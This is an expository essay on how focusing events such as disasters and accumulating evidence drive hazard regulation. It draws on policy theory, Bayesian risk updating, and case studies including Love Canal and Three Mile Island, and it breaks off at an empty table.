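# Focusing Events and Accumulating Evidence as Triggers of Hazard Policy

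## What counts as a focusing event and what counts as a policy response

Governments regulate many hazards, including nuclear reactors, oil tankers, medicines, aircraft, and factory waste dumped in rivers. Political scientists have long noticed that the rules for such hazards often arrive soon after a disaster, even where engineers or doctors had described the danger years before. They call a disaster that draws attention in this way a focusing event. This pattern raises the question of whether public institutions act on evidence as it accumulates or only after a shock. The answer matters to anyone with evidence of a danger that has not yet caused its worst harm, including people who now worry about advanced AI.

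Many scholars assume that shocks lead to new policy. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a history of the American drug law of 1938, called it "a commonplace assertion" that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They also complained that hardly anyone had examined the assertion, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues repeated the complaint in *Recalibrating risk* (2017). Part of the trouble is that people use both "focusing event" and "policy response" loosely. Commentators have applied the first term to everything from an oil spill to a pandemic, and a minister can describe anything from a speech to a statute as a response.

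### Birkland's definition

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it broadly. It could mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, wanted something he could measure. In *After Disaster* (1997), he limited the term to disasters and defined it more strictly, and he used the same definition in work published in 1998. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes this five-part definition in full.

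A focusing event is sudden, so people can say when it happened. Its suddenness also lets officials claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which shifts the blame from human failure to chance.

It is relatively rare. Harm that recurs every week turns into a statistic.

A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The second half of this criterion covers accidents that kill nobody. It would also cover the "warning shot" of AI debates, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible.

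The actual or possible harm from a focusing event falls on a definable place or "community of interest", such as the people who took one medicine. Kingdon used transport as an example. Flying is safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are spread across a country and over a year.

Finally, policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at virtually the same time, so an agency or company that would rather keep a problem among specialists gets no advance notice.

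Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events. The adjective matters because nobody can tell on the day of a disaster how much attention it will get or for how long. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, which revised much of his own theory, Birkland (2019) called the approach "entirely retrodictive", meaning that observers find out how focal an event was by watching what follows. He had usually watched for two years. The adjective also helps prevent circular reasoning. If a researcher counts only disasters that changed policy as focusing events, then "focusing events change policy" is true by definition. Birkland's five criteria describe the event itself, so a disaster can meet all of them without changing policy.

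Focusing events differ from what Kingdon called indicators, which are statistics and other measures that track a problem over time. Disease counts are the usual example. Birkland wrote in a 2006 book that in public health "problems become known slowly", as figures accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues used the distinction to argue that COVID-19, which many commentators had called a focusing event, does not fit the definition. Experts had expected a pandemic, the harm had no geographical boundary, and it unfolded over months and then years. COVID-19 still took over the agendas of Congress and the national press, so a problem can get wide attention without meeting the definition.

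Events and indicators are also harder to tell apart than the definition implies, and DeLeo and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between them. Officials learned of the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic through case counts, as with any other disease, but the counts rose so fast that they had much the same effect as a sudden shock. Events and indicators differ largely in how quickly the harm becomes plain and whether officials have time to prepare before it does.

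### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon thought a disaster could change policy only with the help of other conditions. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and described three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention, which they notice through indicators, feedback on existing programmes, or focusing events. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft, criticise, amend and gradually get used to. The politics stream consists of party control, interest-group pressure, and the public mood as politicians perceive it. Occasionally the three line up briefly, so that officials care about the problem, have a workable answer available, and have a political motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs are the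 people who prepare proposals and wait for a window.

In an invented case, a mountain country has 300 cable cars and no national inspection rule. For six years an engineers' association has published figures on worn cables and circulated a draft bill for yearly inspections, but the transport ministry has not acted on either. In February a cable snaps and nine skiers die. The association's president presents the bill on television that evening. An election is ten weeks away, and neither large party wants to defend the old arrangement. Parliament passes the bill in April. The ministry would have kept ignoring the bill if no one had died, and parliament would have spent those ten weeks arguing over what to do if no bill had been ready. A government four years from its next election might have promised a review and waited for media attention to fade.

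The central point of *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) is that the solution is drafted before most people have noticed the problem. Officials' attention shifts in days or weeks, but a proposal can take years or decades to become technically sound and acceptable to enough people. Once a window of opportunity opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. Windows can also open without a disaster. Cairney cites Michael Howlett's quantitative study of Canadian politics, which found that elections opened them most often.

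Much of what a legislature adopts after a disaster therefore predates the disaster and may fit it badly. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The American political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the main laws were already in force.

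Kingdon's scheme is still widely used. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) takes it as a starting point, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 peer-reviewed articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also report the standing criticism that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. It is circular to say that a window opened because policy changed and that policy changed because a window opened. The scheme is useful when researchers can identify the proposal, the motive and the moment separately, preferably before the outcome is known.

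### Four things that "response" can mean

Suppose the cable-car country's new law comes into force and the finance ministry then pays for one inspector. Whether the country has responded to the accident depends on which of four outcomes we count as a response.

Attention, such as news stories, speeches and legislative hearings, is the easiest response to get and to count. Birkland's own statistics were largely counts of testimony to Congress. Formal proposals are bills, draft regulations and the recommendations of official inquiries. Adopted rules are binding statutes, regulations and standards. Money or enforcement means budgets, inspectors, fines and closures, without which a rule has little effect. The cable-car accident led to attention, proposals and rules but almost no money or enforcement, since one person cannot examine 300 cable cars in a year. A researcher who looked only at the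 statutes would still record the response as a success.

At every stage, some real cases go no further. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, seldom lead to policy change. Birkland and Regina Lawrence traced the debate after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. Politicians and journalists blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents, indifferent communities and inadequate school budgets. Congress eventually passed laws on the two matters it could easily address, harsher penalties for the shooters and money for school security.

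In other cases, governments adopt a policy but do little to carry it out. Most countries accepted the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but Cairney describes implementation as highly uneven, and almost non-existent in some countries. In 1912, Cleveland, Ohio, had an ordinance that forbade refineries to release oil into the Cuyahoga River, but the city rarely enforced it, and the fine was ten dollars. That year, a spark from a tugboat lit oil leaking from a Standard Oil dock, and five men died.

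DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, because many post-disaster laws simply send more funds to existing institutions without anyone asking whether those institutions had been doing the right thing. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues describe a range of responses in *Policy Shock*, the book that contains their 2017 chapter. "Cosmetically masking inaction" is at one end of the range, and the other responses include stronger incentives, reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

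### Three questions to ask of any case

With the terms fixed, three questions get most of what a case history has to offer:

1. What did people already know about the hazard before the event, and what were they already doing about it?
2. What did they learn from the event that they had not known?
3. What changed afterwards, in which of the four senses, and did it last?

A disaster can reveal a problem to the public that specialists already knew about. Birkland once assumed that focusing events bring new information about causes and so narrow the debate. By 2019 he had changed his mind, arguing that an event adds information only if it reveals a new cause or a new measure that could have limited the damage. September 11 mostly did neither for people who worked on aviation security. They already knew that airport screening was lax, and the idea of an attack on the flight crew was not new to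 them. The attacks drew attention to aviation security, and these specialists then brought forward a wide range of existing proposals, from bomb detection to checks on airport staff, many of which had little to do with box cutters and unlocked cockpit doors. When an event brings attention but no new information, the same evidence could in principle have supported the same policy years earlier, so something other than ignorance must explain the delay.

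Answering the third question requires a long study period. DeLeo and colleagues studied disease outbreaks over 25 years, partly because policy dynamics often take a decade or more to become visible. Birkland looked for an event's effects on the agenda within two years.

### Two traps

To learn whether disasters cause reform, a researcher has to count the disasters that led to no reform and find out how often reform comes without a disaster. Starting from famous reforms and looking back for a disaster behind each one can mislead. Suppose someone lists twenty safety laws and finds that a disaster came shortly before eighteen of them, or 90 per cent. If 600 comparable disasters happened in the same period, only 3 per cent of disasters led to a law, and with disasters that frequent, almost any law would have one shortly before it by chance.

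Focusing events and policy change can each occur without the other. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change, and they cite the American acid rain programme of 1990 as a reform that no crisis preceded. They acknowledge that their book mostly covers crises that were followed by change, because they wanted to know how regulators respond rather than whether they do. The link between events and change is much weaker in research that includes events without policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues found across 85 countries that the frequency and severity of natural hazards were generally unrelated to improvements in policy for reducing disaster risk.

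The other mistake is to credit an event with a change that was already on its way. The Cuyahoga River is the best example because it burned so many times. On June 22, 1969, oil and debris caught fire under two railway bridges in Cleveland. American environmental officials and campaigners have since cited this fire as a cause of the Clean Water Act of 1972. Adler (2002), in *Fables of the Cuyahoga*, checked the local newspapers and found that firefighters had the blaze under control within thirty minutes, that the damage came to about $50,000, and that the *Cleveland Plain Dealer* gave it five paragraphs on an inside page. *Time* magazine made the 1969 fire famous that August with a photograph of the 1952 fire, which had done between ten and thirty times as much damage. Neither the 1952 fire nor the deadly 1912 fire had produced a federal water law.

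By 1969, people were already acting. In November 1968, Cleveland's voters had approved a $100 million bond issue to clean up the river, by two to one. Congress had passed a water pollution act in 1965. Tom Jorling, a former senior staff member of the Senate subcommittee responsible, recalled in E&E News in 2019 that by the month of the fire the committee already accepted that the nation's water law needed a complete overhaul. He said the committee had put it off for two years only because the task was too big for that Congress.

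Adler, a law professor, doubts that federal control was the best remedy, so he has a reason to stress what Cleveland did for itself. His own sources include a federal report of October 1968 that still ranked the river among the most polluted in the country. But the National Park Service's *The 1969 Cuyahoga River Fire*, which makes no such argument, gives much the same account: "Changes were already in motion." The main difference from 1952 was that the public had become worried about pollution and was looking for a symbol, which the small fire provided.

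The fire may still have had an effect. Jorling also remembered that each oil accident of 1969 put more pressure on lawmakers. In Birkland's later view, this is typical of events, which can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create new policies by themselves. The useful question is therefore how much later the change would have come without the event, and what form it would have taken.

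The American drug law of 1938 shows why the form of a policy response matters. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Senate had held hearings on a replacement for the old law of 1906 as early as December 1933, almost four years before the deaths that are usually said to have led to the new law. The FDA's own history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, lists what the agency's officials were asking for after Franklin Roosevelt's election: food standards, a ban on false claims for drugs, powers over cosmetics and medical devices, clearer rights to inspect factories, and control of advertising. The list does not include government review of new drugs before they go on sale, which no drug needed until 1938. Congress may well have passed a new law anyway, but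 the review requirement probably owes a good deal to the elixir deaths.

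## Theories of why institutions move after shocks or slow evidence

Political science's most influential explanation for delays like the one in aviation security is that governments have plenty of information and very little attention.

### Limited attention and sudden change

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in the early 1990s to explain why policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, even when the institutions stay the same. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from the observation that a legislature, like a person, can give serious attention to only a few things at a time. It leaves everything else to policy communities, which are made up of the officials, experts, firms and advocacy groups that work continuously on one hazard. These communities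 can move thousands of issues along at once through small bargains that few outsiders notice.

Baumgartner and Jones call a policy community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It rests on rules about who takes part in decisions, and on a simple, favourable image that the public accepts. Civilian nuclear power, for example, was once associated with economic progress and technical expertise. While the image lasts, outsiders see no reason to interfere, and insiders can meet most complaints with minor adjustments, which keep policy stable through negative feedback, much as a thermostat keeps temperature stable.

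Specialists lose their monopoly over an issue when outsiders start to see it differently. For example, nuclear power specialists began to lose control of the subject when opponents talked about danger and environmental damage. Politicians who had stayed away then feel entitled to a say. Their involvement attracts press coverage, which attracts more politicians, and small changes in circumstances can then produce large changes in policy. The newcomers may also create agencies or rewrite the rules about who decides. These changes remain after the public loses interest, so a short burst of attention can have effects for decades.

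Institutions can also move without a disaster. In the late 1960s, American press coverage of crime, the share of people who called crime the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three drove the others. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising and many cities had riots, but no single event stands out as the cause.

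Baumgartner and Jones compare policy to a pile of sand. If grains fall onto it slowly and steadily, most of the landslides are small and a few are huge, although the grain that sets off a huge one is no bigger than the rest. Similarly, an abrupt change in policy may follow "a mighty blow" or a series of minor events that add up. Kingdon uses the idea of policy windows to describe similar moments from the point of view of someone with a proposal ready. Baumgartner and Jones are more interested in what has built up beforehand.

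### A threshold model

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) made the idea of a build-up more precise in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*. An ideal government would combine all its indicators of a problem, weight each by its reliability, and adjust policy in proportion to the total. Real officials tend to focus on one or two indicators and neglect the others until they can no longer ignore them. Plenty of information existed about problems at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq, but policymakers treated the subject as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

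Institutions cause further delay. Passing a law takes bargaining among people who can each block it, and opponents who would let a trivial change through will organise against a large one. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles friction. In their computer simulation, a government receives a random signal in each period. If the signal and the backlog of earlier signals together exceed a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds partly or not at all, and the unanswered part joins the backlog. A signal in the opposite direction reduces the backlog, so a problem can fade without a full response. Over a million simulated periods, more friction produced longer stretches of little change and larger jumps, a pattern that also appears in government budgets.

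A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this applies to disasters. Suppose that pressure to regulate a hazard starts at zero and grows by 1 a year as studies and complaints accumulate, and that the government acts when pressure reaches 10. Without a disaster, it acts in year 10. If a disaster in year 6 adds 4, pressure jumps from 6 to 10 and the government acts at once. If the same disaster happens in year 2, pressure rises only from 2 to 6 and nothing visible follows. But pressure then reaches 10 in year 6, so the government acts four years earlier than it would have without the disaster.

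A disaster and slowly accumulating evidence can each supply part of the pressure for a law that passes years later. A researcher who followed events for only two years after the disaster would wrongly conclude that it had failed to change policy. One who started from the law would find no disaster shortly before it and might wrongly credit the slow evidence alone.

The result depends heavily on whether pressure lasts. Suppose a tenth of it disappears each year before the new unit arrives, as officials change jobs and journalists move on. Slow evidence alone then pushes pressure toward 10 but never reaches it, because at that level the yearly loss would equal the yearly gain. The disaster in year 2 lifts pressure to 5.9. By year 6 pressure stands at 7.3, compared with 4.7 if there had been no disaster. By year 20 only 0.6 of the disaster's 4 units remains, and the government never acts.

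| When a disaster worth 4 units happens | Government acts if pressure does not fade | Government acts if pressure fades by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | Year 10 | Never |
| Year 2 | Year 6 | Never |
| Year 6 | Year 6 | Never |
| Year 9 | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| Years 2 and 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 |

In the last row, where pressure fades over time, neither disaster is enough to change policy alone, but the second does so because some of the pressure from the first remains. Newspapers and historians would probably attribute the change entirely to the second disaster.

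People can also influence how much pressure fades between disasters. An agency can keep accident records, an association can keep a draft bill up to date, and a victims' group can meet every year. On this view, such work helps preserve pressure even in years when it appears to achieve nothing.

The weakness of the threshold model is that nobody observes pressure directly, so its defenders can conclude after any disaster that pressure must have been high if reform followed and low if it did not. The model can be tested only if someone measures pressure before a disaster, for example by counting bills, hearings and critical reports.

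### An accident as evidence

The theories so far treat an accident as pressure on a government to act. An accident is also evidence about the hazard, so a government that changes its mind after one may be learning from it. How much it should learn depends on what it already knew, and in a simple case a short formula gives the amount.

Let λ be the unknown rate of accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of λ seems before the new evidence. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has parameters *a* and *b*, is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ), and has mean *a*/*b*. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, interpret it as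 the expectation of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, with a larger *b* representing more confidence.

Now suppose that k accidents happen in T reactor-years. If accidents strike independently and at a constant rate, the probability of that result is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a+k in place of a and b+T in place of b. The new estimate is therefore

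(a + k) / (b + T).

This is a weighted average of the old estimate, a/b, and the observed rate, k/T, with weights proportional to b and T.

Two hypothetical observers both begin with an estimate of 1.0 accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The first has little evidence, and her prior is a = 0.5 and b = 5,000. The second has much more, and his prior is a = 10 and b = 100,000. Then one accident happens in 500 reactor-years. Her estimate should nearly triple, to 1.5/5,500, or about 2.7 per 10,000. His should rise only slightly, to 11/100,500, or about 1.1 per 10,000, because the same accident adds little to the evidence he already had.

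A large reaction to a single event can therefore be rational, and so can a small one, depending on how firm the earlier knowledge was. Critics who call a public reaction hysterical because "it was only one accident" are assuming a firm prior, which they may not have. An abrupt change in policy can also be rational. If a safety device is worth its cost only when the accident rate exceeds 2 per 10,000, the first observer should switch overnight from not requiring it to requiring it.

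The formula also applies to years without accidents. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, point out that each such year should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. In the example, both observers' estimates would take another 9,500 accident-free reactor-years to fall back to 1.0, which is 95 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. If public concern disappears within two years of an accident, new evidence of safety is unlikely to be the reason.

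Estimating risk from the observed accident rate alone gives zero for any hazard that has never caused an accident. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden failures on an electricity grid, used a gamma prior to avoid this problem. Some power sources had not failed in four years of records, and the raw rate would have implied that they could not fail. A government makes the same mistake when it gives no weight to a danger until the first disaster.

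Escobar Rangel and Lévêque doubt that the formula's two assumptions hold for real accidents. Reactors have probably become safer over time, so the accident rate is not constant, and most of the reactors running in one year are still running the next, so the years are not independent. The formula also gives every accident the same weight, whatever its cause. An accident that exposes a faulty valve in forty other reactors should change an estimate much more than one caused by a freak local flood.

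People rarely do anything like this calculation. Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt (2009), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, note that most people have no prior for a danger that never crossed their minds, and cannot reliably reconstruct one later. In a survey of law students published in 2003, around 40 per cent said they had rated their risk from terrorism higher before the September 11 attacks than they did when surveyed. It is also often unclear what to count as exposure. In the case of terrorism, nobody outside the security services knows how many plots have failed.

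Zeckhauser and colleagues conjecture that people raise their estimates of risk too much after a kind of disaster they had never considered, and too little after a familiar one. Their main evidence comes from house prices around St Louis, Missouri, after the great flood of 1993. Prices of flooded and unflooded houses alike fell by about 3 per cent in areas where planners expected a flood about once in 500 years and sellers did not have to mention the risk. Prices hardly changed in areas where planners expected a flood about once a century and the risk was common knowledge, although many houses there had flooded.

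The second result is more persuasive. Two centuries of records are not enough to estimate the chance of a once-a-century flood precisely, the 1993 flood was worse than any before it, and changes to the rivers were raising the risk. Buyers therefore had good reason to lower their offers, but they did not. The first result shows that buyers reacted, though a 3 per cent fall is not obviously an overreaction. A laboratory experiment, *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, also provides some evidence against the idea that people generally overreact to recent losses. Its subjects repeatedly decided whether to insure against an uncertain loss, and they gave past losses about the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. However, they had no newspapers or neighbours to influence them.

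People can overestimate a risk because of statistical errors, even when they are calm. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Inferences from alarming events*, considered hazards that first come to attention through an extreme event, when records of earlier events may not exist. Suppose a coast has its first notorious oil spill, of 30,000 tonnes, after ten years of tanker traffic. A spill of 10,000 tonnes would also have made the news, so the ten years contain one newsworthy spill. If only a third of newsworthy spills reach 30,000 tonnes, spills of at least that size happen about once in thirty years. Someone who assumed they happen about once in ten years would overstate the risk by a factor of three, and Pratt and Zeckhauser found that this mistake can easily cause an error that large.

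### When public alarm feeds itself

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think that the larger errors are social. Their paper *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) begins with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. One person's error of this kind does little harm. But in an availability cascade, people's statements about a danger make it easier to bring to mind, so it seems more plausible and more people make such statements.

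Two motives keep a cascade going. Some people know little about the danger and adopt their neighbours' view, reasonably assuming that their neighbours know more. Each person who does this gives the next an apparent reason to do the same, even though no new information has come in. Other people have private doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to look callous. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to set off a cascade. These activists concentrate on keeping a problem in view, whereas Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs have a solution to promote.

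Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal there. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. More than 200 houses went up nearby. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

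In June 1978, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and began going door to door. That August, New York's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence suggested that officials had exaggerated the danger, but anyone who said so in public risked fierce criticism.

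In 1980, a study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's scientific reviewers had seen it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Later reviewers judged the study flawed, but by then residents had briefly held two EPA officials hostage, President Carter had ordered another 700 families moved, and 80 per cent of Americans polled favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up such sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The follow-up studies that Kuran and Sunstein cite found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents.

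If they are right, one neighbourhood where nobody had proved serious harm led the United States to spend heavily on a risk that Americans in 1987 ranked above every other environmental problem, including indoor air pollution. The reassuring studies may have made so little difference because the subject aroused strong emotion. Sunstein (2002) cites psychological experiments in which differences in probability mattered relatively little under those conditions. The health department at Love Canal also handed out test results without explaining what the numbers meant, and one mother took them as proof that the waste had made her children ill.

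The argument that Superfund was an overreaction has limits. The EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned waste before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978, because it was worried about such sites in general. Love Canal may have been a poor example of a real problem, in which case the cascade sped up a law that the country needed for other reasons. Showing that Superfund was a mistake would require comparing its costs and benefits across all the sites, not just examining the health of one neighbourhood. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to long-neglected problems.

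Love Canal also fits the definition of a focusing event poorly, because nothing sudden happened in 1978. The waste had been there for at least 25 years, and the overflow dated from 1976. A newspaper and a determined campaigner gave the slowly accumulating evidence the political force of a disaster.

### How a shock can prevent learning

These accounts all assume that a shock leads policymakers to address the hazard, even if they go too far. Other researchers think a disaster can make prevention less likely. Nohrstedt and colleagues collect three reasons for this from earlier work, which can be illustrated with the invented cable-car accident that killed nine skiers.

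One theory is that relief competes with prevention for money. The government has to compensate families, replace the cable and support hotels that have lost their season. These needs are urgent and visible, and the money for them may come from the budget that would have paid for inspectors. Earlier studies found this pattern in countries that regularly suffer large natural disasters. Relief might leave the least money for prevention in the countries with the strongest reasons to invest in it.

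Blame is another obstacle. Once the opposition calls the accident a scandal, every fact about it helps one side or the other. The transport minister wants an inquiry to find that a mechanic made an error, and the opposition wants it to find that the minister ignored warnings. Engineers who might have explained what went wrong consult lawyers and say little. The inquiry may then blame someone without finding the cause. Fear of blame can also prompt action, since a minister under attack may adopt a strict rule to show that something has changed, whether or not the rule makes cable cars safer.

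Leaders also want to restore order. After a shock, the public wants to hear that the situation is under control, and restarting the existing system is the quickest way to show this. The cars are running again within a month, officials praise the emergency services, and the ministry announces that its procedures were sound. The ministry will find those procedures harder to change later because it has defended them in public.

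This strategy can fail, as it did at Love Canal, where official reassurance did not calm the residents. It probably works best where a policy community still controls the subject and its favourable image has survived the accident. In the threshold model, a successful restoration lowers pressure without reducing the hazard.

### What would tell the theories apart

A law passed after a disaster is consistent with nearly all of these theories, so that sequence alone is weak evidence for any of them. The theories differ more on cases that get less attention.

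Only the threshold account implies that two equally bad and equally publicised accidents can have opposite results because of what happened in the years before them. It also implies that a major reform can follow a trivial event, or no event at all.

If officials treat accidents as evidence, the size of their response should depend on how much experience they already have. A first accident in a new technology should change policy more than the fifth in an old one. Officials should also respond to near misses and inspection reports, and relax only gradually as years pass without an accident. If they ignore a hundred reports of cracked cables and then act when one cable breaks, they are responding to something other than the evidence.

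Under the cascade account, the response follows publicity and continues after reassuring evidence has come in. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, observe that the availability heuristic, which underlies this response, can push people towards action or inaction. The theory therefore predicts too little regulation of a serious hazard that has no memorable example, however good the studies of it are.

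Only the theories of blocked learning imply that a worse disaster can lead to less prevention. They also imply that relief spending will rise while prevention spending stays flat or falls, and that inquiries will focus more on culprits than causes. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general link between disasters and better policy, which is compatible with these theories. The same result could also arise if disasters helped reform in some countries and blocked it in others, or if pressure faded before it reached the threshold.

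The clearest test of whether officials respond to evidence or to public alarm would be a near miss that hurt nobody, got almost no press coverage and revealed a design flaw that specialists had not known about. Officials would change the rules afterward if they learn from evidence, but not if they respond to alarm.

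## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a near miss very much like the later accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened to let off excess pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. About twenty minutes later, they realised what was happening and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no serious damage. Nobody was hurt, and hardly anyone outside the industry heard about it.

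Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, saw that the incident could have been much worse. One of them, Bert Dunn, warned in an internal memo in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel, and he asked the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so thirteen months later, when the core of another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island, melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) says that the engineers' request to notify similar plants got lost in the administrative process.

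The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did no better. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the later accident, reported that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. On this evidence, American officials learned little from near misses. But hindsight makes the warning look somewhat easier to spot than it was. Utilities sent the NRC thousands of fault reports a year, and Davis-Besse stands out among them because of the Three Mile Island accident that followed.

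### Three Mile Island

The NRC had also calculated the risk from small leaks in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first thorough attempt to work out the chance of a serious accident from the failure rates of individual parts. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed more to that risk than the sudden break of a large pipe.

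Reactor designers had mainly prepared for a large pipe break. According to a *Book Review* of the history *Safe Enough?*, they assumed that the power would also go out and that the most critical pump or generator would fail. They gave much less thought to how a crew might misunderstand several minor faults at once.

That combination occurred early on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A pump feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but a core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. Backup pumps started, but a maintenance crew had left a valve closed, and the water could not get through for eight minutes. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open, as one had at Davis-Besse.

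The control panel did not show the valve's true position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Later they turned off the main cooling pumps, which had begun to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. No one closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The steel vessel around the core at Three Mile Island held. People within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation on average, a twenty-fifth of what a person normally receives from natural sources in a year, and Csereklyei knew of no study that had found an effect on health. The accident still caused a panic. Officials gave confused information, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

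President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations, not equipment. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training, written procedures and control room layout had made those mistakes likely. The commission also counted nine earlier times a relief valve had stuck open at a Babcock & Wilcox plant.

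Three Mile Island brought major policy changes as well as attention and proposals. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for several months. It then required better training, an engineer on every shift to advise the operators, a direct indicator of the relief valve's position, and evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant. It enforced these rules at great expense to the industry. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, largely because the state and county governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The Kemeny Commission proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five-member commission and gave its chairman more power.

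The utilities also created an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, because they had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to examine each site, then shares the site's grade with the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to explain it to people whose own business is at risk. INPO keeps the detailed results confidential, which probably makes plant staff franker but prevents outsiders from checking its work.

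Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) ranks the 1979 accident as the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. But the rules were already tightening before it. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC had taken over regulation in January 1975. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the accident as reinforcing safety regulation that was already growing. The accident seems to have changed the subject of the rules most. The NRC had been concerned mainly with equipment, such as pipes and pumps, and afterwards it was also concerned with the plant operators.

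### How much one meltdown should have changed the estimate

The Bayesian formula (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*) gives a rough estimate of the core-melt rate after Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study supplies the prior estimate, *a*/*b*, of 0.5 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island counts as one core melt, so *k* is 1. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979, so *T* is 500. The result depends on how much confidence the study deserved.

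| Confidence in the 1975 study | *a* | *b* | Estimate before, per 10,000 reactor-years | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
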